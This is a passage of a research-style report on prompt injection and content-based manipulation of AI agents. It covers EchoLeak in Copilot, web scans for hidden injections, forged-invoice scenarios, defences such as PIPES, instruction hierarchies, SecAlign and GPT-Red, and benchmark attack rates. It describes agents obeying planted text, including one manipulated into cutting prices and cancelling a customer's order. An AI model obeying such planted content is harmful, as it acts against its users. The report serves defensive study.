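Some hostile observations contain an instruction, and the attack works if the model obeys it. Others contain only a claim, which may be false or may leave out something important. The agent then does harm while trying to do what its user asked. An attacker can also create a situation that makes a harmful step look like the natural next one. For example, an overdue notice with a late fee due tomorrow makes immediate payment look prudent.

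In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) uses the term *attack by content* for manipulation through false, biased or incomplete information. The paper compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets. The first is an instruction to ignore cheaper competitors, while the second only gives information, a promise of a 90% refund after three days, and is hostile only if the seller is lying. An agent should be open to a genuine discount, so making it immune to persuasion would make it worse at its job.

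The small firm's invoice shows why a claim can leave an instruction detector with nothing to find. Suppose that x is the supplier's real invoice and x′ is a forgery that differs only in the account number. The detector computes a verdict D(x) from the text alone, but an invoice is correct only if

account(x) = r

where r is the supplier's real account number, which the detector doesn't have. Both documents ask for payment, as every invoice does. A detector that flags such requests will flag the honest invoice too, and one that allows them will pass the forgery. A larger or better-trained detector has the same problem, because nothing in the text shows which number is right.

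### EchoLeak

The best-documented failure of a real product occurred in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email containing an instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack took effect when the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it.

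Copilot put mail from outside the company into the same context as internal documents, and it could read whatever the employee could read. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it missed the attacker's email, which resembled ordinary business correspondence. Two other safeguards meant to stop data from leaving through Copilot's answers also failed.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could work against a widely used product with several defences, but it isn't a known case of theft and doesn't provide a success rate.

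A hostile request is hard to spot among the requests colleagues send each other all day, so Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping mail from outside senders separate from internal documents. This separation depends on who sent the message, which is easier to determine than whether its wording is suspicious.

### Hostile text on the public web

Google reported in April 2026 on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software searched for known phrases, then Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

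The real injections Google found included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete files from the user's computer. Google found little sophistication, and most of the injections seemed to come from individual website owners running experiments or playing jokes. Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind that percentage, so the rise could represent a small number of pages.

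An independent study does provide counts. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which amounted to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases and then checked the matches through a mixture of rules and manual review. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real injections. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages:

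9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

The team added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Contributors, such as people posting jobs, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%. Many injections served the site's interests. Across all three data sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

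About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code, so a user looking at the page wouldn't see them.

Khodayari and colleagues also measured whether models obeyed instructions embedded in web pages, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A model can use the structure to tell that a sentence comes from a comment or a header, so stripping pages down to plain text removes a useful clue.

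These low rates come from mostly crude text that wasn't written for a particular agent or task. The figure of 8 pages per million is also a poor measure of the risk to one user, because an attacker can email a target directly or put text where agents doing a certain job are likely to look. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

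A market for attack tools may also be developing. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), the security company Proofpoint found sellers advertising tools for hostile emails and PDF files from about $150 a month. Other tools targeted calendar invitations and web pages. Several of the techniques were still experimental in July 2026, and Proofpoint hadn't established that criminals were using them widely.

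Both web scans searched for phrases typical of injected instructions, so they would miss instructions with unusual wording. They also weren't designed to find false claims. Neither scan would count a fraudulent shop or a fake charity unless its page also contained a recognisable command to AI systems.

### How models respond to false claims

Schlichtkrull tested false claims separately, using 60 fictional cases, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each case, a research agent's search returned a misleading document, which the model could include in or leave out of a summary for the user. The 19 models included it about 88% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 included it least often, at 61.7%, while three models reached 98.3%.

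Fake charities succeeded most often. Models relayed 189 of the 190 charity documents, compared with about 70% of the financial ones. Schlichtkrull suggests that charity fraud is especially hard to check because donors want to act quickly after a disaster, before reliable information is available.

To help the models, the study then added a sentence refuting the document's claim in one version, a critical assessment of its source in another, and both in a third. The table shows how often the models still passed the document on.

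| Help given to the model | Average of 19 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Refutation of the claim | 39% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Warning about the source | 15% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 5% | 0% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation on every model. A refutation may leave a model with two conflicting statements and no reason to prefer either, whereas a warning identifies which one to doubt. Larger models weren't consistently better at using the warnings and refutations. After a refutation, the smallest Llama model passed on 3.3% of the documents and the largest passed on 20.0%.

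Schlichtkrull wrote a relevant refutation and source assessment for every case, but in a real task the agent would have to find these itself. The results therefore show how well models use a successful check, not how often they would complete one. Schlichtkrull notes that leading fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims. The results also include no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. All 19 models are now old, and including a false document in a summary is less serious than sending money because of it.

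Misleading content aimed at software already exists outside the laboratory. Schlichtkrull cites fake listings on online marketplaces that warned human buyers away, apparently to catch bots that might buy after looking only at the product and price.

Manipulative situations are harder to cover with a fixed set of tests because each step can look reasonable on its own. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code's auto mode. No attacks succeeded in the commissioned test, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, but attacks succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of runs in an independent researcher's small, targeted test.

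### Screening claims by plausibility and source

A defence against false claims needs to consider who makes each claim and whether they are in a position to know. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, applies this idea to tool results. A single result often mixes text from several parties without labelling which part came from whom. On a food-delivery service, for example, the platform calculates each restaurant's rating, but the restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. If a restaurant uses those tags to claim a high rating, an agent looking for the highest-rated restaurant may believe it.

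The resulting order looks correct because the user did ask for the highest-rated restaurant, so a guardrail that compares the action with the request will approve it. Kariyappa and colleagues call this a *state-corruption attack* because it changes what the agent believes about the world but not its goal.

PIPES examines a tool result before the agent reads it:

1. It divides the result into units that each have one source, such as a data field or an email.
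2. It checks whether each unit contains the kind of information that belongs there. A restaurant's tags should describe its food, not its rating on the platform.
3. It checks whether a less trusted source contradicts or tries to override a more trusted one.
4. It reports any unit that fails either check. In the experiments, the software then removed the whole unit, but a developer could choose to warn the user or ask for approval.

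A language model judges the free text in steps 2 and 3. For structured data, developers can describe in advance what each field should contain and who controls it. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES uses the agent's recent actions to work out what to expect. If the agent opened the inbox to find a GitHub login code, the relevant email should come from GitHub and contain a code.

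The team tested PIPES on 195 attack cases from six domains, such as food delivery, travel booking and software projects. The attacker controlled one part of one tool result and had up to ten attempts. After each failure, it could read the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict. The table includes three other defences: a guardrail that reviews proposed actions; PromptArmor, which deletes injected instructions; and DRIFT, which deletes injected text and checks actions against a plan. The figures are averages over the six domains.

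| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary task score, Gemma 4 31B | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary task score, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Action guardrail | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

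With PIPES, only four of the 195 attacks on Gemma succeeded, and the average score on ordinary tasks didn't fall for either model. The attacker adapted to each defence, so this is stronger evidence than results from a fixed list of attacks. But the attacker ran on Gemma 4 31B, the same model that PIPES used as its judge, and a more capable attacker with more attempts might do better. Three of the domains had only 20 cases each, so a single success changed the domain's rate by five percentage points.

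PromptArmor, a tool that looks for instructions, stopped more than half of the attacks that worked on an undefended Gemma. The test doesn't show how well it handles claims that contain no instructions, because the attacker could write any text that fitted the field's data type, including disguised instructions.

PIPES also needs reliable information about sources. Most tools don't supply descriptions of who controls each field, so the team had to create them from documentation and sample data. The tests of PIPES didn't cover attackers who control several parts of a result or can fake the information about its source.

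Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass PIPES's checks if it is plausible, comes from the expected source and doesn't conflict with anything more trusted. A forged invoice can meet all three conditions. An account number belongs on an invoice, so it passes the first check. The second check may catch a forgery sent from an unfamiliar address, but not one sent from the supplier's real mailbox after a thief has taken it over. PIPES can then detect the forgery only if it has a more trusted record of the supplier's account number. A harness could instead block payments to any account number that came from an email, however plausible it looked.

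### A second source, and who controls it

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check suspicious claims by looking for other sources, as people often do. The agent would choose which claims to check, search for evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe and explain the decision to its user. Checking everything would be slow and expensive, so the agent should prioritise claims that could cause serious harm if false, such as a change to a supplier's bank details.

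Probability theory shows when a second source helps. Let C be the claim and S the event that the second source agrees with it. Then

odds of C after S = odds of C before S × P(S | C is true) / P(S | C is false)

Suppose an accounting record would agree with a correct account number 95% of the time and with an incorrect one 1% of the time. Agreement then raises the odds that the number is correct by a factor of 95, so a probability of 50% becomes about 99%.

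Now suppose the thief also controls the second source. That source will agree with the false number every time, so the multiplier is 0.95/1, slightly less than one. The agreement doesn't support the claim, even though the agent has checked two sources.

An agent can easily make the mistake of verifying an invoice through the website or phone number printed on it, both of which may belong to the thief. Calling a number from an old contract is a much better check, because the sender of a new email can't change it. Finding more web pages that support a claim doesn't solve the problem, since one person can publish many pages and legitimate websites can copy a false claim from each other.

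Schlichtkrull discusses a method from earlier research that limits the damage when an attacker controls only some of the passages a search returns. The method keeps the hostile passages from obscuring the information in the rest, but the model may still base its answer on the hostile ones. Attackers can also target the sources that fact-checking systems consult, so Schlichtkrull advises caution about giving agents risky powers, such as making payments, even if they check facts.

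### Screens and physical scenes

Some agents operate a computer from screenshots, so they do not see text hidden in a page's code, where Khodayari and colleagues found most injections. However, a screenshot also lacks the code that helps a defence identify sources. PIPES uses a web page's structure to separate it into parts, whereas a screenshot shows the site's own text, advertisements and visitors' comments as one image. To screen the image by source, software would first have to work out which part came from whom.

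Robots have a similar problem with what their cameras see. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, surveyed research on robots and other physical agents controlled by large AI models. They catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 15, 2026, and separated three problems that can look alike from the outside:

| What goes wrong | Example | What a defence has to establish |
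|---|---|---|
| The robot reads real text correctly but treats it as a command | A printed sign, label or screen | Whether that text has any authority over the task |
| An attacker distorts what the sensors detect | A misleading pattern on an object, or interference with light or sound | Whether the sensor data is accurate |
| An attacker falsifies the robot's record of its surroundings | A wrong position for an object or for the robot itself | Whether the record matches the sensor data and earlier states |

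Like the false invoice, a falsified record of where things are can lead a robot to make a harmful plan even while it remains faithful to its user's goal. Only 4 of the 58 attacks directly involved this kind of record, compared with 29 that involved sensors. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts reflect researchers' interests, not how common or dangerous the attacks are.

Researchers have tested some attacks in the physical world. The survey cites *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, which used text on real objects to attack robots controlled by vision-language models, and *Phantom Menace*, which studied physical attacks on sensors. For sensor attacks, though, Liu and colleagues find real-world testing weaker than digital testing. A pattern that works on a stored image may fail when the robot's camera captures it from another angle, at a greater distance or in different light.

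Simulated or text-only tests can overstate or understate the danger of an attack. A model may accept a harmful command that the robot can't carry out because the object is out of reach or a collision limit stops the movement. Counting the model's agreement as a successful attack then overstates the danger. A small error in perception can also change the robot's movement and therefore what the camera sees next, which can cause a larger error. A test on single images would miss this and understate the danger.

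Most defences act at the last stage, where software monitors or corrects the robot's actions. Such a monitor can prevent a collision whatever caused it, but it may not detect that a robot is safely delivering a parcel to the wrong person. Other defences verify where an input came from, compare different sensors or check a plan against formal safety rules. All of them have to work quickly, because a moving robot can't wait long for an answer.

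Text in a robot's surroundings is difficult to filter because the robot needs some of it. A delivery robot should slow down for a wet-floor sign, but it shouldn't change its destination because of a notice on the wall, even if the notice contains nothing malicious. Comparing sensor readings wouldn't help, because the notice is really there and the sensors would agree. The robot needs a rule that specifies what it may change in response to signs, such as its speed or route, and what only its user may change, such as its destination.

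## Training models to rank sources of instruction

Developers try to teach language models a general ranking of instruction sources, so that when instructions conflict, the model follows the source with more authority. A robot uses such a ranking if it slows down for a wet-floor sign but takes its destination only from its user. Training a model this way affects how it treats everything it reads, including text that no filter has inspected.

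### The instruction hierarchy

The idea comes from a team at OpenAI. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator powers. A sentence on a web page could direct such a model as effectively as the developer could. Operating systems dealt with this problem by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the team proposed levels for messages, from highest to lowest:

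1. system messages, which the application's developer writes;
2. user messages;
3. the model's own earlier outputs;
4. tool outputs, such as search results.

A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the goals and rules set at higher levels, which Wallace and colleagues call *aligned*. They call an instruction *misaligned* if it conflicts with those goals and rules or has nothing to do with them. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't continue without obeying them. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, while a question about the equations of fluid flow is misaligned, even though it is harmless.

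### How the training examples work

To teach a model to follow aligned instructions, the team split compound requests into parts. For example, a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish became three instructions: write a poem, use 20 lines, and use Spanish. The team placed these instructions at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the same response as if the whole request had come from the developer.

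For misaligned instructions, the model learned to answer as though it had never seen them. Let x be the legitimate context, z a planted instruction, and y a good response to x alone. Training raises the probability

P(y | x, z)

so the target response is the same with or without z. If someone has planted an instruction in a search result, for example, y is the ordinary answer to the user's question. Where no such answer was possible, the target was a refusal.

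The team had a separate attacker model write the instructions planted in search results, and rewarded it whenever it confused the model under attack. For narrow tasks such as translation, where the text should never change the task, the team first warned a model to treat any instructions in the text as data, and discarded the cases where the model obeyed them anyway. It then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that the model would be cautious without a reminder.

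Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples using supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate the target responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded the kinds of responses that people prefer. Its robustness was up to 63% higher on the main tests than that of a similar model trained without the hierarchy examples. The improvement was up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Describing the ranking in the system message, without training the model to follow it, worked much less well.

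The trained model kept its general abilities but refused more often than the comparison model on two sets of harmless requests. One set contained requests that resembled attacks, and the other contained basic questions about the system message.

Wallace and colleagues also simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a tool result as misaligned. That works for an agent that looks up a sports score, but not for one that must follow documentation to install a program. The team expected its models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

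### Marking data as data

Other researchers replaced the ranking with a simpler division between instructions and data. The model should follow the instructions and never obey anything in the data.

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the format of the input to rank sources of instruction. Ordinary software puts the developer's instruction and the data into separate parts, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The team trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data and target responses that ignore them. Wallace and colleagues contrast StruQ with their own approach, which teaches a model to follow lower-ranked instructions when they align with higher-ranked ones.

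SecAlign, published by an overlapping team in 2025, changes what the model learns from each example. It pairs a good response y⁺, which carries out the real instruction, with a bad response y⁻, which obeys the planted one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here x is the whole input, π gives the probabilities from the model being trained, π₀ gives those from the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both good responses and bad ones to avoid, while StruQ uses only good ones.

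ASIDE, by Egor Zverev and colleagues (2025), changes the model's architecture. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. ASIDE leaves the embedding e of an instruction token alone but applies a fixed rotation R to the embedding of a data token:

- instruction token: e
- data token: Re

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of tokens in data, so the same word has a different internal form there than in an instruction. The rotation affects every token in the data, whereas a marker at the start of a long passage may lose its influence by the end. The model still has to learn in training what the difference means, so ASIDE doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in data.

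All three methods depend on software to identify which text is data. That is easy for a web page but hard for a skill. A skill has to be marked as instructions to be useful, but then any hostile text added to it gets the same status as the rest.

Attackers have also found ways past these methods. Meta entered SecAlign-70B, based on its open Llama model, in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Attacks succeeded against it more often than against the Claude and GPT families, but the models differ in many other ways, so the competition doesn't isolate the effect of SecAlign's training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also included StruQ and a version of SecAlign among the twelve defences they tested with adaptive attacks.

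### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that keeps producing new ones. OpenAI trained it by *self-play*, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models improve by competing with each other:

1. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or a tool's output.
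2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how the defender responds and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

The defender's reward depends on whether it completes the original task, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack. Once GPT-Red was fully trained, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal.

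OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could attack in unfamiliar settings by recreating the scenarios from Dziemian's competition and having it attack an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so the gap may be partly due to GPT-Red making more attempts. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

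GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure can't be compared with the attacker's 84% success rate to measure the effect of training, because the 84% is a share of scenarios with indirect injection and the 0.05% is a share of individual attempts at direct injection. Even at 0.05% per attempt, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 independent attempts.

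GPT-5.6 was also trained against this attacker, so it might do worse against another. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the improvement is broader. On the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and it scored above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities. But an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and the success rate of those attacks has only fallen to "below 10%".

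The gap between direct and indirect attacks persists in a newer model. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the indirect score matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

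Developers are easier to compare on a shared benchmark than on their separate internal tests. Gray Swan builds one from the attacks in its public competitions, and Dziemian's team described the first of these. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has had rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. In the scenarios Dziemian's team used, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as a tool's response, a file or a web page.

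Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them again on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These results suggest that models from different developers share some weaknesses, and that testing a model only with attacks developed against weaker ones will make it look safer than it is.

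Robustness depended more on the developer's training than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a later version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they worked on many models. The Claude models ran without the probes that Anthropic adds in its products. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the given number of attempts.

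| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison doesn't clearly favour any developer, because Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards.

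Fable 5.1 was weakest at operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. In the original competition, computer use was also the weakest area for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although tool use was the weakest for all the models combined. Training may have helped more where a model reads labelled text than where it reads screenshots, which show content from several sources in one image.

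### From one attempt to many

Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% is rounded, and it represents very few successes. Safety classifiers diverted 1,653 of the runs to the older Opus 4.8, and one attack succeeded there. Four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate is

p = 5 / 7,124 ≈ 0.07%

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

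1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹⁵ ≈ 1.0%

which matches the reported figure. At rates this low, 15 attempts are almost 15 times as dangerous as one. With only five successes, however, the true single-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

The same calculation overestimates the risk for the other two models. It predicts 5.8% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5, but the measured rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Rounding explains some of the difference, but successes also tend to cluster in the easier scenarios, so later attempts often succeed where an earlier one already had.

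Clustering is much stronger in results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, an attack on its screen-based computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while about a fifth of scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. A single-attempt rate can't show how much an attacker gains from persistence, so developers also need to report results for larger numbers of attempts.

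### Why a model's score can double

Opus 5 did better in an earlier version of the benchmark. When the model came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September the figure was 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

The test had changed in two ways. Gray Swan's new results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, over a third of the new total. Claude models now also ran with the classifiers that divert some requests to an older model. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but it found that the diverted requests were no easier to attack on this benchmark.

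A score of 2.0% applies only to one set of attacks and one test setup, so it can't be carried over to other versions of the test. Comparing models on the same version is more reliable. Opus 5 scored 2.0% where Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% on the same test, which was an improvement, and Opus 5 still had a lower rate than Fable 5 when both rates rose.

A stronger attacker can change which model is more vulnerable. In Anthropic's coding tests, the earlier version of Gray Swan's attacker Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, well below its rate against Fable 5.1, but the stronger version succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1.

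Models targeted in the competitions tend to score worse on the benchmark afterwards because some of its attacks were written for them. This makes them hard to compare with other models, so Anthropic now reports scores only for models that weren't targets.

*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long business tasks from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the PromptArmor filter. The company describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells security services, but if its description is right, a perfect score on the other benchmarks mainly shows that their attacks are too outdated to challenge this model.

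### When position gives authority

The hierarchy teaches a model to follow the instruction with the higher rank, but the model can't see who wrote a piece of text. It sees only where the harness placed it. Let ℓ(c) be the rank that a piece of content c receives from its position, and a(c) the authority that its real author should have. The hierarchy works as intended when

ℓ(c) ≤ a(c)

An attacker can defeat the hierarchy without confusing the model by getting text into a position that ranks higher than it should. Better training may then make matters worse, because a model that follows the ranking more consistently will also obey misplaced text more consistently.

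In 2024, Wallace and colleagues could assume that only the developer wrote the system message, including its tool definitions. That assumption fails once users connect tools from outside publishers. The table shows how several trusted channels can receive more authority than their authors should have.

| Channel | Rank it can receive | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | System message | An outside tool publisher |
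| Skill's short description | System message | Anyone who publishes a skill |
| Standing instruction file | User message in Codex, system message in OpenClaw | Anyone who can edit the project's files |
| Saved memory | System message in Hermes | The agent, based on a stranger's email |
| Message from another agent | User message | An agent that has read hostile content |

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model refused a harmful request when it appeared in a tool result but carried it out when the harness relayed it as a user message. In the same study, attacks that exploited such changes of rank achieved all 13 of their goals on each of six coding agents. A separate automatic reviewer can make the same mistake, since it also relies on the roles in the conversation to judge what the user has approved.

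Accurate source labels, like those OpenClaw added to messages between sessions, could fix this failure if models were also trained to give such messages less weight.

### What the developers' rankings cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out which sources their models should obey. According to He and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command with four levels of instruction: root, system, developer and user. Root instructions come from OpenAI, and tool outputs have no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar order, but it isn't strict, so Claude has more room to judge whose instructions to follow.

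As summarized here, neither order has a separate level for tool descriptions, skills or memory. Their authority depends on the message that carries them, so the same file can count as a tool result when the agent opens it or as an instruction when the harness loads it.

The 2025 editions of the Model Spec also allow a higher-ranked instruction to delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none. Delegation makes skills possible, because a developer can tell the model to follow the steps in a file. But the developer means to authorize only the legitimate steps, so if one sentence in the file is hostile, the model has the difficult task of working out where that authority ends.

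Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, a Claude model that directs other agents acts as their operator or user, so they should generally follow its instructions. The model should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions. In principle, this protects the directing agent from hostile instructions in a report. It gives less protection to the agents being directed, which have no independent way to know whether an instruction originally came from the user or from a web page that the directing agent read.

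Training and testing haven't kept up with the number of channels. A June 2026 paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), found no published training method with more than three or four levels, and none that had been tested on every pair of levels. Its own method uses five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a more important source. With k levels, the number of pairs that could conflict is

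k(k − 1) / 2

Five levels make 10 pairs. Ranking each of the eight channels described at the start of this report separately would make 28.

Some benchmarks test individual trusted channels. Sakib's team compared tool descriptions with tool results, and other studies examined skills or memory. PromptArmor's benchmark includes an analysis of skills and of the points where an attack can enter. But the best-known scores for frontier models come mostly from attacks in outside content, which has the lowest rank. Gray Swan's competition scenarios put hostile text in tool responses, files and web pages, and the examples OpenAI gives from GPT-Red's training are similar.

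A low score on those tests may be weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is through the other channels. In Sakib's experiments, some models were far easier to attack through descriptions than through tool results. The gap may be smaller in newer models, but a developer would have to test both channels to know.

### Rare failures and security boundaries

The case for relying on training is that successful attacks on the best models have become rare enough for many uses. Fable 5.1 resisted more than 99.9% of single attempts on a benchmark of attacks that had already worked elsewhere. Real attackers usually know less about their target than the competition's entrants did, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice the attack. Training also adds no approval screens and, in OpenAI's tests, didn't reduce the model's usefulness.

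The number of attacks matters as much as their success rate. If a small firm's agent reads 20 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.07% chance of succeeding, the firm can expect one success in about 70 years. At the same rate, a company whose agents read 10 million hostile emails a year can expect 7,000 successes annually. The firm might reasonably accept that risk for an agent that only summarises its inbox, but the company has to plan for regular failures.

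These calculations assume that each hostile email is a random draw from the benchmark's attacks. An attacker doesn't have to choose at random. Suppose that s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, and that a benchmark contains n attacks. The benchmark reports the average

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

but an attacker looks for the a with the highest s(a). The average can be close to zero even if one attack works almost every time.

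Dziemian and colleagues found evidence of this difference. Only 0.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but when the team repeated attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 50% chance of working on the model that reads those inboxes, it will compromise about 500 agents, even if the average success rate across all attacks is low.

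Developers can train models on each new attack they discover, and GPT-Red speeds up that process. The attackers' advantage may therefore be short-lived, but later training does not help the first victims of a new attack.

Critics conclude that a model's tendency to resist attacks isn't a *security boundary*, a barrier that holds whatever the attacker writes. Parameterised queries give databases such a barrier, but training has not given any language model a comparable guarantee. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues recommend combining training with system designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

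Both sides can be right about different uses. A rare failure may do little harm when an agent only drafts replies for its user to check. But if an agent can send money, a single successful attack may do permanent damage, so the firm needs a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

This training also doesn't help with the false invoice that contains no hostile instruction, because the only thing the model could ignore is the account number, which it needs to make the payment. To reject that number, the model would need information showing that it came from a source with no authority to set it.

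## Tracking where information came from

The model lacks a record of where each value came from and what it passed through, but the harness can keep one. This record is the value's *provenance*. If the harness labels an account number as coming from an email and keeps that label attached, ordinary code can block payments to the account, however persuasive the email was. *Information-flow control* uses provenance to limit which values may influence which actions, and enforces those limits outside the model.

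### How labels combine

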